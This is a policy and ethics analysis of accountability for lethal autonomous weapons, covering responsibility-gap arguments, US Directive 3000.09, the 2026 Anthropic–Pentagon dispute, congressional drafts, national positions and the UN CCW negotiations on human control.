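The simplest reply to Sparrow is that someone chose to use the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander controlled whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous system might make mistakes. It considers this enough for moral blame, even if the commander could not have predicted the particular mistake.

This is right about a careless launch. We blame drunk drivers for crashes they were in no state to avoid, because they chose to drink and then drive. But almost any weapon might hit the wrong person, so the possibility of error alone cannot make a launch blameworthy. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable and whether the commander took the trouble to find out how large it was. If both are true, the commander still made the decision and can explain it, but may not deserve punishment if the strike goes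 wrong.

Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard that would let an army use an autonomous weapon only if someone had explicitly accepted responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could foresee. A named person would then have a strong reason to demand better testing and stricter limits. The arrangement is harder to defend as a basis for punishment, because volunteering to take the blame for a colleague's crime does not make a soldier guilty of it.

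*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests collective responsibility as part of the answer, though it would still prohibit weapons with no human on or in the loop. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) maintains that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than from the technology. This is largely convincing for existing weapons, because an army can name who is responsible for testing the software, for telling commanders about its faults and for authorising its use. Doing so would not produce a culprit for every accident, but people would find it much harder to claim that someone else was in charge.

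### War torts

States are already responsible for violations of IHL by their armed forces and must make reparation for the resulting injuries. Crootof argues that this responsibility should cover autonomous weapons, whether they are treated as equipment or as soldiers. She proposes a category of "war torts", named after the civil wrongs for which people can sue in domestic courts. A war tort would be a serious violation of IHL for which the state has to pay, even if nobody committed a crime.

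Crootof wants states to be strictly liable for autonomous weapons, so that they would pay for the harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. If liability depended on negligence, victims would bear the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. Strict liability shifts that cost to the state, which buys the weapons and decides where to use them, and so gives it a financial reason to choose safer ones. Crootof thinks governments might accept this more readily than criminal blame. The United States eventually paid the families of those killed by the USS Vincennes but never admitted fault.

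Under Crootof's 2016 proposal, a state would owe nothing for a mistaken but lawful attack, because such an attack involves no violation. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extends the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians.

Getting states to agree to war torts would be difficult. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but few have come into force. War torts would also leave part of Sparrow's demand unmet. Compensation can support a family and encourage a government to be careful, but it does not identify anyone who decided that their relative should die, or explain why.

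### Explaining a strike and justifying it

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists having no one to blame separately from being unable to explain a decision to others. An army might identify the responsible officer and still not know why the weapon fired. Even if it knew exactly why, it might not have a good reason for the attack.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to search a valley for an hour and attack trucks carrying rocket launchers. It hits a truck delivering water pipes and kills the driver. The weapon's log contains the camera images, the software version, the time of the match and a score of 0.93 for "rocket launcher". It also shows that the link was working and that the supervisor had four seconds to abort.

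If the log is complete and unaltered, investigators can use it to establish the sequence of events. They can rule out a stray command, check whether the weapon stayed inside its permitted area and compare what the supervisor saw with what the sensors recorded. They can't tell from the score why the software classified the lorry as a launcher. It may have mistaken the pipes for launch tubes, or it might equally have reacted to the lorry's colour or the dust behind it.

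Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an example of how a plausible explanation can mislead. A program seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Anyone who explained its correct answers by the shape of the animals' ears would have been wrong.

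Investigators could test the explanation about the pipes by running the same software on the original images with the pipes edited out. If the score stayed near 0.93, the pipes probably did not cause it. If the score fell sharply, the explanation would have some support, although the editing could also have changed the image in other ways that affected the result. Reading the code is unlikely to show what caused the score. Crootof points out that large programs can contain millions of lines by many programmers, none of whom knows the whole program, and that even the designers of a neural network may not know why it produced a particular result.

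A correct account of the cause would still not justify the strike. The driver died because the pipes looked like launch tubes, but to justify the attack, the commander would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the weapon in that valley, that the precautions were adequate and that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. A log can contain evidence on all these points, including the commander's own notes and any limit set before launch. But if nobody considered what other traffic used the road, analysing the log afterwards cannot replace that judgement and can show at most that a careful commander might have made the same decision.

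Now suppose searchers find rockets hidden under the pipes. The army could truthfully say that the lorry was a military target, but the commander did not know about the rockets and the software had not detected them, so the rockets were not the reason for the strike. The discovery would matter a great deal in assessing the harm, but it would not show that the decision was careful.

People also give tidier reasons than the ones they acted on. Still, investigators can question them, compare their statements with other evidence and ask what would have changed their minds. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were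 wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. His account may show that the mistake was understandable, and it also gives others specific claims to check and a person they can question further.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what kind of control would keep people responsible for a machine's actions. Their account of meaningful human control adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. The new account applies this to people and machines acting together and sets two conditions:

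- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. A system that tracks whether children are present at a target would detect them if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. It must also act on that information, so when the commander's reasons include sparing children, detecting them should stop the attack. No system will be perfect, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

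In the valley, the commander wanted to destroy rocket launchers and spare civilian drivers. The weapon would have attacked a lorry whether it carried launch tubes or pipes, so it failed to track the difference that mattered most. If it had hit a real launcher only because it was reacting to the dust behind the vehicle, it would still have failed to track that difference, but the army would have recorded a success. An army can therefore have a record of correct hits without having control of the weapon.

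Whether tracing fails depends on what people knew. Suppose the engineers knew that pipes confused the software but assumed that the army would deal with this, while the commander accepted responsibility for the mission but believed that the weapon could recognise pipes. Nobody both understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for its use, so nobody meets the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap. If the commander had launched the weapon despite a warning from the engineers, tracing would succeed and a prosecutor could argue that the commander was reckless.

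Meeting the condition is difficult for commanders. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists questions a general should consider before using such a weapon, including how well it can comply with international humanitarian law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it immediately. Official procedures can require a general to consider these questions, but they do not ensure that the general can answer them.

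The account does not require a person to approve each strike shortly before it happens, which Peter Asaro, a philosopher and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has demanded. An attack under human control can still be unlawful. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians may satisfy both of the account's conditions for control, yet would plainly be guilty.

Nathan Wood (2026) thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines a smart thermostat that adjusts his office to suit his own body temperature. On a day when he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition could fall ill. The thermostat has not responded to his moral reason for keeping the room warm, but he still considers it under his control. He is at fault for not thinking of the colleague. Wood distinguishes systems that extend the user's will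 from those to which the user hands over the decision. He argues that a weapon can extend a commander's will even when nobody can intervene after launch, provided the commander has set suitable limits on its use.

Wood's example works because he knows what the thermostat will do. The commander in the valley did not know that the target profile would include lorries carrying pipes, and limiting the weapon to one hour and one valley did not reveal this. Wood's description would fit much better if thorough testing had shown which vehicles the weapon would attack, and surveillance had shown that no others used the road. His disagreement with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would then matter less in practice, because all three would expect the commander to understand the weapon before launching it.

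### Dignity and the error rate

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if someone could always answer for them. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. Asaro had argued a year earlier that nobody may delegate the decision to take a human life to an automated process. On this view, a person facing death is owed the attention of someone who can understand what killing means and decide against it. The person does not get that attention from a machine that processes them as a set of sensor readings, however accurate the readings are.

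In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) takes seriously the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings, but raises the related objection that the weapons fail to express respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply published later that year, argues that they do not differ from accepted weapons in this way. An artillery crew shelling a grid square knows nothing about the individuals in it, and a person killed by a bomb gets no more consideration because somebody pressed a button miles away.

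The comparison with artillery weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful. It does not show that killing with either is respectful, and a defender of the dignity argument could also criticise long-range bombardment. The dignity argument is strongest where a human would otherwise have looked at the particular person and had the chance to hold fire. It is much weaker against a weapon that intercepts missiles or attacks an unoccupied radar.

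The opposing argument is about how many people die. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a software architecture that, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), aimed to make autonomous weapons more reliable ethical agents than human combatants. Machines do not panic or avenge a dead friend. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article prompted Bo's reply, adds that people anchor on first impressions and trust the wrong information, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets. He also argues that a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the existing one, since soldiers who make honest mistakes are not criminals either.

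If machines did kill fewer civilians, that would be a strong argument for using them. Someone living near a battlefield has good reason to prefer a weapon that wrongly hits two vehicles in a hundred to a soldier who wrongly hits five, even if only the soldier can be put on trial. Sparrow's requirement that a person be responsible would then protect the dignity of the dead but lead to more deaths. Anyone who defends the requirement on grounds of dignity has to say how many additional deaths would be acceptable, or explain why the number should not count.

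Bo points out that armies lack the statistics on human targeting errors needed for a fair comparison with machines, and that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in a new place. States have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. Targeting also requires more than recognising objects correctly, because deciding whether an attack is proportionate requires a judgement about values. Bo also rejects the idea that existing failures of accountability are inevitable. In existing targeting systems, analysts can blame the commander's demands while the commander blames the analysts' information, and adding software lets both of them blame the software too.

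Bo's more basic objection is that armies rarely choose between a human and a machine. People select the training data, write the target profiles and decide where to send the weapon, while software increasingly determines what they see. An error may begin with a mislabelled photograph and end with an officer who trusts the result. Comparing a soldier's error rate with a weapon's would miss much of this interaction.

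Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have led to a different outcome in Afghanistan, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. Using software only as a check would leave a person to answer for the attack and might prevent some of the mistakes that worry Arkin and Heller. It would help only if the officer paid attention to the software, which the crew of the Vincennes did not do.

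## What national military rules require of commanders and operators

The law of war does not clearly require a person to approve each target, so a government that wants such a rule has to write it for its own forces. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but even senior officers have misread them. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. He is "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

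Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and considered the new version an inadequate response to the risks.

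### Which weapons the US directive covers

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the Department of Defense's directive, classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after activation, even when a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

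A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator fires a missile at three tanks that a drone has just filmed, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it chooses which of the three to hit. If the operator sends the missile to search a valley for any tank of a given model, the missile is autonomous.

Missiles that lock on to a target after launch are harder to classify. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. It sets no minimum probability. On an empty sea, the sensor may be almost certain to detect only those targets, but in a busy shipping lane it could easily detect something else.

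The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It presumably would not cover a program that only ranks targets for staff, as Lavender does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would close this gap.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase also appears in the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and neither version defines "appropriate".

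The clause is mainly a rule about design. A weapon can comply if it lets people exercise judgement at some point in planning or carrying out an attack, and the decision to launch may be enough. In the earlier example, a commander sends a loitering weapon into a valley for an hour to look for rocket launchers. If the commander has studied the valley and set sensible limits, the Pentagon could regard that as an appropriate level of judgement, even though nobody looks at the lorry full of water pipes before the weapon hits it.

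There is a good case for this flexibility. A ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles, while an attack on lorries near a village may call for much closer human review. A rule strict enough for the attack near the village could stop the crew from defending the ship in time. The drawback is that the Pentagon decides for itself how much human judgement is appropriate for each weapon, and outsiders have no standard for showing that it has required too little.

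The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise the required judgement. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and included in the directive, add that its personnel remain responsible for how they use AI. Commanders must therefore answer for the decision to use the weapon, but the directive imposes no general duty on them or their operators to approve each strike.

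### Time, area and the power to stop

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of the directive mentioned time but not area. Neither that version nor the current one sets a maximum time or area, so a commander could in principle choose ten minutes or ten hours.

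The weapon in the valley would have to stop or request instructions if the hour ran out or if it drifted over the next ridge. With the link jammed, it could not request instructions, so it would have to stop. This protects people outside the limits but does much less for the lorry driver, because a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence inside the valley, with half an hour left, has not exceeded any limit of time or place.

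A commander could impose a tighter condition. The clause also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which might include an instruction to ask for help whenever the recognition score falls below 0.95. The lorry scored 0.93, so that instruction would have given someone a chance to look at the picture. But the directive leaves the commander to think of this, and a threshold of 0.90 would not have triggered a request for help.

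The controls must also give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One of the AI principles goes further and requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But it sets no deadline, so an army might argue that being able to ground the weapon after a bad strike is enough to comply.

The directive sets stricter requirements for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which by definition let a person intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Pentagon does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. Whether anyone can stop a particular strike therefore depends on the kind of weapon the force has bought and, in practice, on whether the communications link is working.

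### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Pentagon's research chief in the first review and its acquisition chief in the second.

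Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, respects limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they look for test evidence, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in how and where forces use it. They must also see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is the directive's clearest provision for correcting mistakes, though it can only prevent later wrong strikes.

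Experimental work before formal development does not need approval. The Pentagon counts a prototype as fielded once a force puts it to operational use, to keep forces from using prototypes to avoid the rule.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what officials approved. This threshold is looser than the Red Cross's standard for repeating legal reviews. An army that keeps retraining its recognition software could go a long time without another senior review, because each update might look minor even if a year of updates had changed the weapon substantially.

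Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

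Most of these exemptions seem reasonable. A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at its own ship is among the least controversial autonomous weapons. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than it looks, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. It allows only equipment, or "materiel", to be targeted, but equipment may have people aboard. The exemption might cover a gun on a drone boat that fired automatically at an approaching speedboat, which could belong to a fisherman.

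The exemptions remove only the senior review. The requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review still apply, and a regional commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in a different role must get specific approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials who would conduct it requests a waiver. The waiver clause has no expiry date and does not require a later review. Urgent needs are common in war, so how much protection the review gives will depend heavily on how often deputies grant waivers.

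Outsiders cannot check how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and adds that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons in January 2023. A spokesperson gave much the same answer that September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The silence may mean that few weapons needed a review, that the Pentagon classified the results, or that it interpreted the exemptions generously, and each explanation would have different implications for how well the system works.

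### Who has to report a failure

The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An attack on a lorry that the commander never meant to hit would be an "unintended engagement". Developers have to reduce the probability and consequences of such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level.

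No clause explicitly requires an operator to report a failure or anyone to investigate it. Testing officials set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service, and the armed services monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require more tests. This could reveal a pattern of errors, but only if crews recorded them as errors. Separate US rules cover investigations of civilian harm, but they depend on someone noticing the harm.

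### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter limit. US forces used the company's AI model, Claude, in the capture of Venezuela's president in January and on the first day of the war with Iran, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Anthropic was therefore willing to support military operations, but it objected to the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

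A new Pentagon policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and the two sides went to court. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

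Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly that current AI models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

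The two positions sound close, but "human involvement" can mean very little. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander's decision to launch may be the only human involvement a weapon needs, provided it has passed its reviews. The lawful uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open could therefore involve weapons that Anthropic's restriction ruled out. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive by itself, whereas it needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

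Anthropic could reasonably expect to be heard on reliability, since a developer may know more than a customer about how its model fails. The Pentagon's strongest point was about authority, since voters can remove a government that uses force badly but have no such power over a supplier. A company's restriction also binds a military only while it buys from that company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were preparing to shift all their classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks. If those suppliers have accepted "any lawful use", the practical limits on autonomous weapons are again those set by the law and the directive.

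### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It directs the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and requires the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum does not specify what the new directive should require of a commander. It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting their legal and policy obligations. A revised directive could use those passages to require a working abort mechanism, or it could treat a person's ability to reprogram a weapon between missions as sufficient corrective action.

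The text is much more specific about suppliers. The government must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely consider this a response to the Anthropic dispute.

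Such a rule has a sensible basis, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon in mid-battle might endanger the soldiers relying on it. But it also means that an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault must persuade the military to act, because the engineer's company cannot suspend the software itself. The memorandum does not require the military to have a fast route for such warnings, though that seems an obvious addition.

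A week after the order, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a quick rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). His office listed questions about friendly fire and the protection of civilians in countries that host US forces, with answers due by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

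The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In the final week, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that building human control into the systems would achieve more than redefining autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had not published a new directive by late September and does not appear to have done so by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" will stay in the directive, or whether or how the senior review will change.

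The Pentagon is already expanding its use of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. The command's mission is to help build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. If it succeeds, the officials responsible for senior reviews could have many more weapons to review and receive many more requests to call the need urgent.

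### What the Senate would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its own rules in June 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Today traces most of the text to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise it, whereas the directive's central clause requires only that the design allow them to. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. To make these terms more concrete, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would have to receive adequate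 monitoring data, and systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

For the lorry in the valley, the record might show which parts of the image raised the score, if the software can produce that information. The supervision requirement could matter more. A drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its link would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless lawyers decided that a weapon designed for supervision still complied when supervision failed.

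The committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses can expose a fault before anyone dies. If a supervisor aborts a strike after noticing that the software has mistaken a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, other units with the same software could learn of the fault that afternoon. The repository would still depend on crews recognising and reporting their mistakes.

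Kelly's amendment would turn existing Pentagon policy into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abandon it by rewriting a directive. That policy does not require human approval of each strike, so O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's suggestion that the amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain is true only in a loose sense. Arms Control Today describes the committee's text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only absolute ban concerns the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

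The text would write the senior review into law and assign part of the testing to the Pentagon's independent test office. The administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the new duties hard to carry out.

The committee sent the whole bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his amendment, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put safeguards in the final bill, and late that month Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering some. The provisions do not appear to have become law by early December. The Senate draft would have created a version of the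 new command, but the Pentagon's memo of 30 November allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for it.

### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain uses several phrases for human control. Joint Service Publication 936, the British military's 2024 directive on AI, requires "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove. The wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". As a NATO member, Britain also supports the alliance's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" to AI.

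The Red Cross and many critics of autonomous weapons prefer the term "meaningful human control", but Britain's explanation of it is closer to the American approach. "Involvement" can include design, testing and the limits a commander sets before launch. A British commander could probably use the weapon in the valley if the Ministry of Defence judged those measures adequate for the context. The phrases alone do not establish whether a person must be able to abort a strike, or who must report one that goes wrong.

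China has put the ability to stop a weapon at the centre of its position. In a paper for the UN talks in 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point during the task;
- nobody can terminate the attack once it has begun;
- they kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions and targets;
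- they can learn and expand their capabilities beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, which makes the category extremely narrow. Few armies would want a weapon that they could never stop and that attacked without regard to its target, so they would give up very little by accepting the ban. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside the category, even if the operator had only two seconds to use it.

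China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. A loitering weapon that kept hunting after losing its link would not meet that standard, but if it were not indiscriminate or capable of learning, it would not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon either. China has not made clear how its forces should treat weapons between the two categories. Its paper does not say which officer decides on an attack or reports a failure, and China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

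Russia has told the UN talks that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Its suggestions include making systems more reliable and limiting what they target and where and how long they operate. It has also said that a human operator or a "higher-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. If that control system were software, the weapon could meet this condition even if no person could stop it. Russia's statements, like China's, do not establish who must report a mistaken attack.

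Israel's position is nearer to that of the United States. It has said at the talks that human judgement will always be part of using such weapons and that people apply it throughout a weapon's life, including development and testing, so some decisions could be made well before an attack. The Israeli military describes a more direct human role for targeting software, saying that analysts must independently check that each proposed target meets the legal requirements. That would put an identifiable person between Lavender's output and an attack, although the rule's value depends on how much time analysts have and what they can check.

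According to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, all four countries and the United States were investing heavily in military AI and resisting a new treaty on autonomous weapons in 2023.

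## What states have agreed and refused in the UN drafts

The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Israel all belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict arms such as blinding lasers and some mines. Its parties, now 128, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2017 they moved the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Any one of those five governments can therefore block a rule that everyone else wants.

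### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In April 2013 the British non-profit Article 36 published a paper on UK policy that called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" excludes an operator who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it, since that person controls very little. Campaigners and many governments adopted the phrase. In its later work on target profiles, Article 36 describes sensing, analysis and force as happening within an "envelope" of time and space with no human engagement. This helps explain why supporters of meaningful human control also want to keep that envelope small.

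States never reached consensus on the phrase "meaningful human control", and it does not appear in the eleven guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted in 2019. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principles refer instead to "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A programmer's work years before a strike could count as such interaction.

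In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could join the drafting without committing to one. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised the draft, called the "rolling text", between sessions.

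By December 2025 the text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The programme of the final session, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), includes a side event whose title mentions "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The wording then changed again. In a statement to the group on 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the finished report the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had used the same word order. Read strictly, that phrase requires a person to judge but leaves open who or what controls. This could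 be useful to Russia, which has suggested that a "higher-level control system" might switch a weapon off.

### Which weapons the text covers

In den Bosch turned the rolling text into a draft report, which he circulated on 7 July 2026 and revised on 3 September. The group continued past the scheduled end of its session on the evening of 4 September and adopted the final version in the early hours of 5 September.

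The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The law professor Aurel Sari writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would have left it out, partly because a government could point to a token human contribution to one of the three functions and claim that its weapon fell outside the definition.

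The definition covers a weapon even if a person has set the parameters of its target, so it includes the loitering weapon that searches a valley for rocket launchers. It also covers a weapon when a particular use kills nobody, such as a strike on an unoccupied radar. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main definition. Panama objected to narrowing the text in this way, because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

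The 2026 drafts added an exclusion for weapons whose targets people have already chosen, and delegations argued about it in the final week. In a transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), Ireland warns of a loophole. The longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. If an operator picks out a convoy of four army lorries and the weapon reaches it two hours later, two of the lorries may have turned off and a bus may have joined. Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to cover only "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen every vehicle in the group.

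In den Bosch kept the phrase "specific group of targets" but explained it on the record before the adoption. In the United Nations transcript, he describes it as a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and leave the weapon to find targets in that class, the definition applies. The US directive makes much the same distinction.

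He also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was built for. So an army could not exempt an armed drone by describing it as mainly a surveillance aircraft. His explanation did not address Ireland's point about elapsed time.

### Limits on an attack

The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". It also recommends ways to limit a weapon's effects, stating that states "should" restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously.

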